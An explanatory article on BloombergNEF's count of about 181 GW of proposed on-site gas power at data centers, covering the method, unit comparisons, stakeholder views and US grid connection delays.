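# BloombergNEF's count of 181 GW of on-site gas power planned at data centers

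## What BloombergNEF counted

In November 2026 the energy research firm BloombergNEF reported that developers had proposed about 181 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired power plants alongside data centers, including 165 GW in the United States. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor or the demand of 750,000 US homes, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?*. Data centers have usually bought their electricity from the public grid. Developers who want to burn gas on site instead mostly say they cannot wait the years it takes to get a grid connection.

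The figure comes from BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom*, a report of about 75 pages published on 11 November 2026. Only about three pages cover the scale of on-site gas, meaning gas-fired generation at or beside a data center that supplies it directly. Most of the rest covers grid policy in 17 markets. The report uses the tally of gas plants to introduce its argument for connecting data centers to the grid faster.

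The study was commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charitable organization of Michael Bloomberg, whose company owns BloombergNEF. The organization also funds campaigns against coal and gas power. That is a reason to read the policy advice with some care, but less of a reason to doubt the count, since others have also found many of these plants. The research firm Cleanview had counted 97 GW in the US by August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*.

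### What the total takes in

BloombergNEF's analysts build their tally from permits, news reports and company announcements. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) describes this method for an earlier edition, from March, which counted 114 GW. An air permit application is much stronger evidence than a press release, which doesn't commit a company to build, because the applicant has already paid engineers to specify the equipment. Such a count also tends to include projects that developers have quietly dropped and to miss unannounced ones.

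The customer is often hard to identify. According to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, the available documents largely obscure which technology companies are behind the plants, and Hürriyet Daily News describes analysts piecing together clues to connect a 7.5 GW plant in Texas with Amazon. The count covers data centers in general, as EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) points out, although the 181 GW is commonly described as gas power "for AI". AI is probably behind most of the recent growth, but its share can't be worked out from the total.

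The 181 GW total includes projects at different stages and on different timelines, from those only announced to those already under construction. According to EconoTimes, BloombergNEF presents it as an indication of potential scale, not a forecast. In December 2025, Energy Connects reported that BloombergNEF expected all US data centers together to need 106 GW by 2035. Developers have now proposed 165 GW of on-site gas power in the US, more than one and a half times that amount. Some of the excess may be spare generators, which a site without a grid connection needs to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and the demand forecast may have been too low. Even so, for all 165 GW to be built and fully used, the country's data centers would have to grow far beyond that forecast or give up the grid almost entirely, and neither looks likely.

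### Where the plants would be

More than 90% of the capacity BloombergNEF counted is in the US, according to its press release. The Guardian's report on the count mentioned plants in the US, the UK and continental Europe, which could suggest that the three had comparable shares. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) observed in *Pipe dream*, a newsletter article on Britain's data centers, that the press release does not mention the UK. Subtracting the 165 GW in the US from the total of 181 GW leaves 16 GW for all other countries combined. The UK and continental Europe must have less than 16 GW between them, since EconoTimes notes that BloombergNEF also charts proposals elsewhere.

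British coverage also compared the total to Great Britain's peak electricity demand, putting it at about four times as much. The ratio depends on which peak is used. Anthony at GridteamAI uses 45 GW, which the energy regulator Ofgem gives as the most Great Britain drew in any half hour of the winter of 2025-26, and 181 divided by 45 is 4.0. Earlier in the year, the Guardian's *New datacentres 'risk doubling national peak power demands'* (Milmo and Ambrose, 2026) used the same figure when it described 50 GW of requested connections as 5 GW more than Great Britain's average peak.

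A government figure for peak demand gives a lower multiple of 3.5. *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, cites a UK winter peak of 51.5 GW in 2025, and 181 divided by 51.5 is 3.5. The UK peak includes Northern Ireland, but Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population and cannot account for a gap of 6.5 GW. The gap is more likely due to method, because measures of national demand differ in whether they include the electricity that small generators feed straight into local networks. The comparison can be no more precise than "three and a half to four times".

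Nine-tenths of the pipeline is in the United States, so US peak demand gives a better sense of its scale than the demand of a much smaller country. Peak demand in the contiguous United States has been about 750 GW in recent summers. The US proposals come to a little over a fifth of that, which is still a very large addition for one industry to plan for itself.

### Power, energy and the demand forecast

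Gigawatts measure the rate at which electricity flows. Annual consumption, fuel use and emissions depend on energy, which is that rate multiplied by time. For whole countries or industries, energy is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to one gigawatt sustained for 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW plant running constantly at full power would produce 8.76 TWh a year, but no plant does this. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of what it would have produced at full power. At a capacity factor of 60%, a 1 GW plant produces about 5.3 TWh a year.

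Analysts also measure gas in terawatt-hours, by the heat it gives off when burned, which leads to confusion with electricity. In April 2026 the trade body for Britain's gas networks said that seven data center applications had secured gas connections, for a total of 15.4 TWh of gas. Burning that gas in the engines or small turbines that fit on a data center site would yield only 6 to 8 TWh of electricity if, as Anthony at GridteamAI assumes, such machines convert 40 to 50% of the fuel's energy. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* gives what looks like the same quantity, a little over 15 TWh, but describes it as electricity and attributes it to more than 100 UK projects that have asked for gas. If it is instead fuel for seven sites, it corresponds to between 1.2 and 1.5 GW of plants running at a 60% capacity factor. More connections may be secured, but the figure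 suggests that the firmest British plans are small compared with the American ones.

All these plans rest on a forecast of very fast growth in demand. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), the press release that accompanied the report, forecast that data centers worldwide would use 2,354 TWh a year by 2035. That would be almost four times the present level and 7% of all electricity use, equivalent to a constant draw of about 269 GW. If developers built the whole 181 GW and ran it at a 60% capacity factor, on-site gas would produce about 950 TWh a year, or two-fifths of the forecast consumption.

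BloombergNEF has raised its forecast quickly. Its 2025 outlook put data centers at 4.5% of electricity demand in 2035 and nearly 9% in 2050, according to Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants*. By May 2026 its figure for 2050 was 10%, City AM reported. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also expects steep growth, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A doubling by 2030 and another by 2035 would roughly match BloombergNEF's quadrupling, although Morales's headline figure is for AI data centers and BloombergNEF's is for all data centers.

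BloombergNEF raised its US demand forecast by 36% between April and December 2025, mainly because of a wave of new early-stage data center projects, according to Energy Connects. Many of the proposed gas plants presumably come from the same wave, so the demand forecast and the gas tally are not fully independent. If developers are announcing more data centers than they will build, both numbers are too high.

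### Kinds of plant

The terms "on-site", "behind-the-meter" and "off-grid" mean different things, though writers on the subject use them almost interchangeably. Hürriyet Daily News calls the same group of plants both "behind-the-meter" and "off-grid". The differences affect how a plant would run and what would happen to it once a grid connection arrived.

"On-site" describes only where the plant is and whom it supplies. "Behind the meter" means the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so its power reaches the data center without crossing the public grid. The data center may still have a grid connection and draw on both supplies. An off-grid site has no working grid connection, either temporarily or permanently, and must generate all the power it uses. A private power plant does not necessarily make a data center independent of the grid. *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*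 reports that at Meta's Socrates project in Ohio, two private gas plants with a combined output of 400 MW will supply a data center that consumes 1 GW, so at full load the other 600 MW must come from elsewhere.

The machinery also varies. A gas turbine compresses air and burns gas in it, and the hot gases spin a shaft that drives a generator. A single-cycle plant releases the exhaust while it is still at several hundred degrees Celsius, and typically turns 35 to 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant first uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. A modern one can reach about 60%. The extra equipment takes longer to build and suits large installations.

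The difference matters substantially for the climate. To produce 1 TWh of electricity, a plant at 40% efficiency burns 2.5 TWh of gas, while one at 60% burns about 1.7 TWh. Carbon dioxide emissions rise in proportion to the gas burned, so the less efficient plant's emissions intensity (the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity) is about 50% higher. Because turbines are in short supply, some developers are using engines instead of large turbines. Engines can be installed sooner but pollute more, as Chacko (2026) reports in *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*. A total in gigawatts does not distinguish between these machines, so two pipelines of the same size could have quite different emissions.

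### The argument BloombergNEF builds on the count

BloombergNEF argues that developers are planning their own gas plants because slow grids in the US and Europe are delaying data centers whose owners could earn a great deal by switching on early. It says these plants emit more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than the grid does in the markets where developers are building them, and that the US plants would emit 345 million tonnes a year if every announced project went ahead. Developers intend many of the plants as bridge power, to run only until a grid connection arrives. But once a plant exists, it may be cheaper to keep running than to replace, in which case the gas use continues for years, an outcome known as lock-in. BloombergNEF concludes that governments and grid operators in developed markets should connect data centers to the grid faster and keep making the grid cleaner.

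The tally supports the claim about developers' plans. It cannot establish that these developers would have dropped gas if they could have connected to the grid sooner, because it doesn't record what projects' backers would otherwise have done. BloombergNEF also acknowledges that most policies for speeding up grid connections are too new for anyone to evaluate how long data centers wait under them or how they affect emissions.

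The firm also does not recommend faster connections unconditionally. Among emerging markets, it sees the greatest near-term problem where data centers can already connect to the grid fairly quickly but the grid depends heavily on coal. Faster connections there can increase fossil fuel use unless cleaner power plants are added as fast as demand grows.

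## Four views of the gas plans

Views of the gas plans fall roughly into four groups. Developers and equipment suppliers defend the plants as the fastest way to get power. Climate campaigners and local groups oppose them. Some energy analysts attribute the plans to slow grid connections and would speed those up first, while others doubt that most of the proposed plants will ever produce power. These views can overlap, since someone who doubts that half the plants will ever run may still object to the rest.

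### Developers and equipment suppliers

A data center earns nothing until it has electricity, and its expensive chips soon go out of date. An owner facing a wait of several years for a grid connection may therefore do better with power that costs more but arrives sooner. K.R. Sridhar, the chief executive of Bloom Energy, told investors in July 2026 that "time to power is really time to token revenue", according to Benzinga's *Bloom Energy Says a Four-Year Backlog Isn't a Trophy. It's a Confession* (2026). Tokens are the units of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for.

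Bloom sells fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of by burning it, so Sridhar has a commercial interest in the argument. But Michael Thomas, the founder of Cleanview, which sells market data and not generators, explains the buyers' behavior in the same way. "All that matters is speed to power," Thomas said in Axios' *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026), adding that the largest cloud companies will pay Bloom's relatively high prices to get it. Other purchases also suggest that buyers are in a hurry. The environmental magazine Grist reports that Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, signed a $1.25 billion deal for 29 jet-engine turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has yet to unveil its airliner. Crusoe would probably have gone to an established turbine maker if it had had more time.

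Suppliers usually attribute the gas plans to a grid that can't keep up with demand. Caterpillar, which makes engines and turbines, introduces its sponsored podcast *Powering Data Centers in a Constrained Grid* (2026) with the line "Power demand is surging as the grid lags." Bloom surveyed 156 decision-makers in and around the data center industry in April 2026, and 61% of developers said they planned to bring their own power if the grid could not meet their needs. This shows that developers are willing to generate their own power as a fallback, but not that they prefer to.

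The suppliers also argue that a data center with its own power plant reduces the burden on other electricity customers. A very large new customer may need new lines and power stations, and utilities often recover part of the cost from other customers. In *AI Data Center Growth Hinges on Solving Both Power Constraints and Community* (2026), Bloom Energy's chief marketing officer, Natalie Sunderland, presents on-site power as a way to "reduce strain on local infrastructure" while communities are resisting new projects. *"Behind-the-Meter" AI Projects Surge in U.S.*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, a US industry group, reports a similar view from an energy company's chief executive, who expects data centers to supply more of their own power as the affordability of electricity becomes a bigger issue.

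This argument is more convincing about power lines than about fuel. On-site plants draw on the same gas supply and turbine factories as utilities' plants, so they can still raise other people's bills. They can also shift strain from the electricity grid to the gas network. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, says Ireland's utility regulator worries about whether the gas network can cope with data centers that generate their own power. The regulator is consulting on a discount for sites that agree to have their gas interrupted at busy times, and Murphy expects those sites to burn diesel instead.

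Some developers prefer gas engines for technical reasons too. Titus Low Carbon Ventures, which is building half a dozen data center parks in Texas, plans to install hundreds of small engines alongside solar and wind power. Its president, Jeff Ferguson, told Grist that engines handle the rapid swings in a data center's demand better than turbines do. They can start in about a minute, compared with about an hour for a traditional power plant, and 200 of them are unlikely to all fail at once.

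Once a grid connection arrives, the on-site gas plant can serve as backup, a role that diesel generators fill at most data centers now. Alexander (2026) reports in *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis* that during two heatwaves in July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and in Washington, DC, asked data centers and other large customers to switch to their own power to help it avoid blackouts. Nearby residents saw black smoke from the diesel generators, and a gas plant would probably have been cleaner. The article includes the retort that thanking data centers for this help is like thanking an arsonist for a bucket of water. Critics are unimpressed because data centers are a large part of the reason the grid is short of power.

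The backup argument assumes that the data center will eventually join the grid, but suppliers disagree about whether it will. Many developers describe their plants as bridge power. Bloom Energy's *2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026) instead says that companies increasingly include on-site generation in their long-term plans. Sunderland goes further in everything PE's *Bloom Report Signals Shift to On-Site Power for AI Data Centers*, writing that developers are "increasingly designing campuses to operate independently of the grid". Bloom sells generators and would benefit from this shift, but if it is right, many of the plants will be permanent, primary sources of power.

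### Climate and community opponents

Opponents accept that the plants make commercial sense but object to what that reasoning leaves out. David Pomerantz directs the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog that monitors utilities and promotes renewables. In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026), he describes "immense, immense pressure" across the industry to get power fast and says of the companies, "They're sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty."

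Many campaigners worry most about how long the plants will last. Jenny Martos manages the gas plant tracker at Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that collects energy data to support a move to clean energy. In the group's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world for new gas* (2026), Martos said the US was "doubling down on gas power at the expense of the energy transition". Martos warned that the new plants could lock in emissions or become stranded assets, meaning plants that lose their use before they have paid for themselves. A single plant is unlikely to do both, but whoever approves it today accepts both risks because they don't know whether AI demand will last. In e-mc2.gr's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*, Martos called the plants a way of "hard-wiring decades of pollution" to meet a need that flexible, clean power could serve.

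Cara Fogler of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that tracks utilities' gas plans, adds that coal plants that stay open and new gas plants are together "potentially boxing out clean energy". Fogler is concerned with the whole power system, in which every new gas plant takes up demand that a new wind or solar farm might have met.

Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico raises several of these objections. The developer, BorderPlex, wants to power a $165 billion data center campus with 2,880 MW of single-cycle turbines, more than the generating capacity of central New Mexico's main utility. It calls the two groups of turbines "microgrids", a term that normally means small self-contained power systems. "To call this a microgrid defies common sense," Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told Grist. Because the plants would stay behind the meter, the project does not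 need approval from the regulators who enforce the state's climate laws. Cox argues that the turbines would be stranded if demand for AI fell short, because they can only burn gas and the state would neither need them nor be allowed to use them under its climate laws. BorderPlex has promised jobs and tax revenue to a rural county with few other prospects, and a resident could reasonably weigh those benefits against the risk.

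Neighbors often have more immediate worries. Developers in Bloom Energy's survey named electricity prices, water use and strain on the grid as the local concerns most likely to affect their projects. By May 2026, US lawmakers and local authorities had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums. Much of this opposition is to data centers in general. On-site gas may ease the fear of blackouts, but it brings a power station's noise and exhaust close to people's homes.

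In Britain the argument is as much about government policy as about individual plants. The government's Data Centre Covenant, published alongside the 2026 Budget, offers faster planning decisions and reserved grid connections to data centers that meet five tests, including lower bills and environmental standards. It also allows them to generate power on site until they are connected to the grid. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centers in Scotland, told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and would "throw our climate commitments under the bus". A government spokesperson replied that ministers expect data centers to use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". Developers of several large projects, including some near Slough and Cardiff, are already considering on-site turbines,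 so the limits will have to be fairly strict to have much effect.

Foxglove objects to the growth of data centers, wherever their power comes from. Its advocacy director, Donald Campbell, said that building "just a fraction" of the proposed data centers would mean a huge burden on energy supplies and far more climate pollution. Campbell was responding to requests for grid connections, not to plans for private gas plants. Foxglove's head of strategy, Tim Squirrell, called the British government's original estimates of data center emissions "nonsense magic beans thinking", according to City AM's *Britain's data centres are eating the grid*. The government has since revised those estimates about a hundredfold.

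### What the technology companies promised

Much of the criticism in the US concerns promises that the largest technology companies made before the AI boom. Amazon has pledged to reach net-zero emissions by 2040, and Microsoft to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Amazon now backs a large gas plant in West Texas, known as GW Ranch, in Pecos County, and Chevron is building another for Microsoft about 30 miles to the west. According to regulatory filings, the two plants could together emit up to 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, Day and Chediak report. That is a little under half the emissions of Washington state, where both companies have their headquarters. Such filings usually describe the most a plant could emit, so actual emissions would probably be lower.

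Drew Wilkinson, a former Microsoft employee who organized colleagues to press for stronger climate measures, says that the firms that once set the standard are now bringing "net new fossil infrastructure online at a breakneck pace". Spokespeople for Amazon and Microsoft told Day and Chediak that their climate goals have not changed. Amazon is also exploring solar power and batteries at the Texas site. A new gas plant is easier to reconcile with Amazon's goal, which has a 2040 deadline, than with Microsoft's, which is due in a few years.

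The companies were already moving away from their targets. Fortune (2026) found from their sustainability reports that emissions rose by nearly 50% at Google, 33% at Amazon, more than 23% at Microsoft and more than 60% at Meta over roughly the first five years of their commitments. Private gas plants can explain little of that rise, because hardly any were running. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) reports that developers had announced about 90 GW of behind-the-meter generation for US data centers by August 2026, but only about 2 GW was operating. Emissions from the new plants would mostly add to the rise already reported.

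The companies' best defense is the amount of clean energy they buy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had contracted about 135 GW by late February 2026, nearly four times as much as three years earlier, according to the data firm S&P Global. Those contracts help pay for wind and solar farms, some of which might not exist otherwise, and have recently extended to nuclear and geothermal power. But they do not reduce a gas plant's own emissions. Carbon capture can, but Trellis' *What the rise of natural gas-powered data centers means for emission-reduction pledges* found that Google was the only major cloud company using it to deal directly with emissions from gas.

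Pledges also cover only part of the industry. S&P Global found that 35% of the companies it assessed with data center operations had no net-zero commitment. Public pressure over broken pledges may work on Amazon or Microsoft, but it gives campaigners little leverage over a new developer that never made a pledge.

### Those who would fix the grid first

Pomerantz says companies don't care whether their power is clean. If that is true, a fast connection to a cleaner grid should satisfy them. BloombergNEF bases its advice on this reasoning and calls a grid link "the more sustainable option in developed markets". A grid gets cleaner as wind, solar and nuclear plants join it, while a gas plant emits about as much per unit of electricity in its twentieth year as in its first.

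BloombergNEF also sees little prospect of replacing on-site gas with on-site renewables. They take up more land, and operators cannot turn them up on demand. A grid eases both problems because it collects power from wind and solar farms over a wide area and can draw on other plants when their output falls. In many places, the grid may be a data center's only practical source of renewable power at all hours.

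Others in this camp think much of the delay is avoidable. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that agrees to cut its use or run on batteries in those hours could get a non-firm, or flexible, connection before the operator has built new lines. Jesse Jenkins, who heads an energy research group at Princeton University, and Astrid Atkinson, the chief executive of the grid software company Camus, discussed the benefits of flexible data centers on the energy podcast Volts. The host described the industry as being in "a big old sprint for gas". Camus would gain from more flexible connections, while Bloom gains when fewer data centers connect to the grid.

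Location can also help. Scottish wind farms often produce more electricity than the lines can carry south, so the grid operator pays them to stop. Fintan Slye, who heads Britain's National Energy System Operator, invited developers of large data centers to build in Scotland, where they could use that power, and promised, "we will help you." Jane Flegal, an American energy analyst, argues in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* that the rush to gas should prompt a closer look at the costs and bureaucracy that hold back "clean firm" sources such as nuclear and geothermal power, which can run regardless of the weather.

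Ireland's experience partly supports the grid-first camp and partly undermines it. Alexander reports that long queues and a temporary halt to new connections around Dublin pushed data center operators toward "islanded" sites that run on gas turbines, as this camp would expect. But data centers that did connect used 23% of the country's electricity by 2025. Murphy says they have taken all the renewable capacity added since 2017, leaving the grid no closer to being free of fossil fuels. This is why some opponents of gas plants also oppose faster connections. Jones approves of Denmark moving data centers to the back of the queue.

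BloombergNEF accepts part of this objection. One way to speed up connections is "bring your own generation", which requires a large customer to add enough generation to the grid to match its demand. The firm notes that in many US regions the new generation can be another gas plant. The gas would then be burned at a plant on the grid instead of at the data center, which would help the climate little unless the new plant is more efficient.

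### Doubters of the pipeline

Announcing a power plant costs little. A landowner who hopes to attract a technology company needs a plausible source of electricity, and a planned gas plant provides one. The backers of the plants BloombergNEF tracks include investor groups still looking for tenants, and Day and Chediak write that the rush has produced "phantom projects and long-shot pitches". Backers without a tenant have difficulty borrowing the money for a plant, which makes it hard to reserve a turbine.

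Martos (2026) says that hardly anyone can now tell the "pie in the sky" proposals from those that developers might build. Global Energy Monitor's tracker lists many projects with no named equipment maker, and some with no start date. Jeff Dennis, who leads the Electricity Customer Alliance and has long worked on power markets, takes a milder view. He told Axios that the pipeline gives an accurate sense of direction in the near term, but that the long-term projections are "highly uncertain", partly because many of the data centers are themselves speculative.

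Tim Hade doubts that there are enough people with the skills off-grid data centers require. He is a senior vice president at Voltus, a company that pays businesses to reduce their electricity use when the grid is short. On an ordinary grid, hundreds of power plants share the work of keeping supply equal to demand from second to second, but an off-grid data center has to do this alone. That takes "really, really, really sophisticated electrical work", Hade said in an interview that Latitude Media reported, and "there just aren't enough of those people". Voltus benefits if data centers stay on the grid, but the record so far supports Hade's view. Latitude Media counted only one off-grid facility in operation, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. His argument applies less to sites that will have both a gas plant and a grid connection, and BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have a grid connection.

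BloombergNEF's own analysts share some of the doubts. The firm has described about 50 GW of on-site gas projects as speculative, because their developers have given no timeline. Mark Daly, its head of technology and innovation, told Latitude Media that even the historic build rates behind its data center forecast could prove "too generous". Most new projects come from first-time developers, who are more likely to run into trouble with land, finance or power. Daly also said that "developers want these projects built" and pointed out how much money has gone into the sector.

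Anthony at GridteamAI calls BloombergNEF's total a fine number for a headline but "a poor one for a British reader", because so little of the planned capacity can be in Britain. The article also argues that even a few British gas connections could use up a large share of the gas-fired power that the country's 2030 clean power plans allow.

Thomas and Martos reach similar conclusions about the US. Thomas expects no more than a quarter of all proposed US gas plants to operate, but told Axios that this is still "a lot" for anyone who thinks the country should build no new fossil fuel plants. Martos says the projects that go ahead are "locking in emissions, and pushing up electricity prices". These concerns are consistent with doubts about the total, because building fewer plants would reduce the likely harm but would not make the remaining plants harmless.

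### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much climate damage or local pollution faster AI development could justify. Much of the rest is about facts, including whether slow grid connections are why developers choose on-site gas. Sridhar has said that Bloom is growing fastest in states with good gas infrastructure and favorable rules for on-site power, and Project Jupiter avoids climate regulation by staying behind the meter. If developers choose gas for reasons like these, faster connections would replace less of it than BloombergNEF hopes.

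How much of the pipeline developers build will determine whether the plants are a national problem or mainly a local one. Their effect on the climate also depends on their net emissions, which are their gross emissions minus what would have been emitted without them. If a data center would otherwise have connected to the grid, other power plants would have burned more fuel to supply it, but if it would not otherwise have existed, nearly all of its plant's emissions are additional.

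The plants' total emissions depend as much on how long they run as on how many are built. A plant that runs for three years and then serves as emergency backup emits far less than one that runs for thirty, and suppliers disagree about which to expect. If solar power with batteries, or a flexible grid connection, could be ready as soon as a gas engine, developers could no longer justify gas by its speed. If nothing cleaner is as fast, opponents are in effect asking developers to wait or to build fewer data centers, and some say so openly.

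## Is the grid the cause? Connection delays in the United States

Most developers who plan to burn gas on site blame the time it takes to connect to the grid. Planned AI data centers typically need 100 MW to 1 GW each, according to *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026), and developers have applied to connect hundreds of them at the same time. Most US utilities designed their connection procedures for customers that use less than 50 to 100 MW and apply occasionally.

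### How a data center gets connected

The developer usually starts with the local utility, according to *Understanding large load interconnection*, a guide from the clean energy nonprofit RMI. Together they send a request to the company that owns the high-voltage lines, which works with the regional grid operator if there is one. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) divides a complete process into seven steps, though most places don't have all seven.

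The connection process begins with informal talks about the site and how much power it needs. The developer then files a formal application, with technical details and a deposit, and the utility quickly checks whether nearby lines have room. Engineers then carry out a system impact study, simulating the grid with the data center attached to find lines that would overheat and places where the voltage would drop too far, including when other equipment fails. This study produces a list of upgrades, and a further study turns the list into engineering designs. The developer and the utility then sign an agreement that sets out who pays for what and by when, and construction and testing follow.

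AI data centers make the studies harder. In July 2024 an ordinary grid fault in northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed more than 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Suddenly losing that much demand can destabilize a grid as much as losing a large power station. Engineers now want detailed models of how each site will behave, but developers often supply the information late or change their equipment partway through, and the engineers have to repeat the work.

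Even so, the studies probably don't account for most of the delay. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the central US, has a 90-day process for studying and approving a large customer paired with its own power plant. The grid upgrades take far longer. They may include new lines, a substation to lower the voltage for the site, and the substation's large transformers, which can take years to arrive. Major substation and transmission work often takes five to ten years, much of it spent on planning and permits. Thomas and Matevosyan estimate that developing a data center takes two to three years, so a finished project that has passed every study can still sit idle while the utility builds its connection.

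A shortage of power plants can also delay a connection. The grid operator PJM holds auctions to pay plants to be available in a future year. According to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), the December 2025 auction fell 6,623 MW short of its target, the first time the whole region had failed to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability standard. A data center there could have all the wires it needs and still be unable to count on full power when demand peaks. An on-site plant solves both problems, which helps explain why developers find it attractive even where the lines have room.

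### How long the waits are

The most widely quoted wait is seven years, for Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. It comes from a 2024 letter by the transmission arm of Dominion Energy, the main utility there. Bloomberg's *Data centers face seven year wait for power hookups in Virginia* (2024) reported that Dominion expected connections to take one to three years longer than before, up to seven years in total. The longer wait applied only to sites of more than 100 MW, and not to projects Dominion had already evaluated. Axios (2024) put the typical wait before then at three to four years, so the new range was roughly four to seven.

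Seven years was a maximum, and the letter is now more than two years old. Later accounts tend to omit the conditions. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives waits of "up to 7 years" for Northern Virginia without mentioning the size threshold, and Rabobank gives 36 to 84 months for grid connections in general. Rabobank also cites a national average of about five years from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but this is how long new power plants take to go from requesting a connection to operating, not how long their customers wait.

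Waits in Virginia have probably not become shorter since 2024. By February 2026 data centers had asked Dominion for 70 GW, nearly three times its record peak demand, according to JoJack (2026), in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, told PJM that connected data centers accounted for only 4 GW of the utility's peak demand in 2025. Many of the requests will not lead to a connection, but Dominion had contracts for more than 48 GW by the end of 2025 and added over 5 GW in the following months, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity*. The contracted sites alone would need about 13 times as much power as Dominion's data centers used at the 2025 peak.

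Central Ohio, which is also in PJM, may have the clearest evidence of a long wait. The utility AEP Ohio told PJM in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data center demand in its territory until the last quarter of 2031, about six years later. That wait applies to all of the new demand, whereas Dominion's seven years was the worst case for the largest sites. Meta's Socrates project, with its two private gas plants, is in Ohio, so at least one prominent example fits the developers' explanation well.

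Some reports give even longer waits, on weaker evidence. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says approval can take up to a decade. News From The States reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has said Dominion's queue in Virginia could take up to 15 years to work through. The coalition was arguing against Dominion's plan to process requests in batches and limit the power available in each. Its figure is a projection for the whole queue under that plan, and no customer has yet waited that long.

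In Texas, the usual measure of the problem is the size of the queue. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had more than 410 GW of requests from large customers in March 2026. By August it had 474 GW from more than 1,800 projects, over five times the state's record peak demand (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). A queue that large makes a long wait likely for new applicants, but it doesn't show how long earlier ones waited. Rabobank describes the backlogs in PJM and in the Midwest's grid operator, MISO, as more severe than the one in Texas, and says faster permitting has helped draw data centers to the state.

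That changed in August, when Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals until state agencies had audited every data center in the queue. Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026) reports that ERCOT then delayed Batch Zero, its first attempt to study large customers in groups. About 300 large data centers could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), but many other projects fall outside the order.

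Power can also arrive in stages, which a single wait time doesn't reflect. Some Texas utilities will supply part of the power a site requested while they finish the upgrades, and PJM also offers interim service. A developer facing a six-year wait for full power might get a fraction of it much sooner and could use gas for the rest.

### Why the queues are so hard to clear

Much of the demand in these queues will never materialize. According to Abbott, about 90% of the new requests in Texas are for data centers, which would be around 425 GW. In July 2026, BloombergNEF forecast that all US data centers would need about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Those figures are well above the firm's December 2025 forecast, but the new data center requests in Texas alone are about twice the 2033 figure for the whole country.

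Developers have good reasons to apply for more connections than they intend to use. They often can't find out before applying how long a connection will take or what it will cost, so some submit several applications for a single facility and build wherever the terms are best. Others apply before they have a customer, because a site with a place in the queue is easier to market. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes the large number of projects in queues to low technical and financial requirements for entry, and notes that many of those in ERCOT's queue have yet to submit required studies.

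These extra requests slow down the serious ones. Utilities have a limited number of engineers, who must study a duplicate as carefully as a real project. Where they study requests one after another, each result depends on the projects ahead in line. If a 1 GW project drops out, the next applicant may no longer need a substation, and the engineers have to redo its study. The delay encourages other developers to file more applications as insurance.

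Grid operators struggle to identify speculative projects because developers apply to individual utilities, and the regional operator may learn the details only much later. A company that approaches three utilities about one data center can look like three customers, especially if it uses confidentiality agreements or applies through different subsidiaries. Early on, a well-funded project and a speculative one may both consist of an option to buy land and a set of drawings.

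Forecasters therefore discount the requests instead of trying to judge each one perfectly. *Speed to Power* (Frick, 2026), a Berkeley Lab presentation, lists the usual adjustments: the probability that a project will open, the share of its requested power it will use, how quickly it will reach that level, and how late it will be. For example, a forecaster who thinks a 1,000 MW project has a 50% chance of opening, and would use 70% of its request if it did, would add 350 MW to the forecast. PJM also checks for duplicate requests. Even after discounts, its 2026 forecast has large customers adding 39 GW by 2030 to a system with a peak of 154 GW. Speculation greatly inflates the queues, but they also contain a great deal of real demand.

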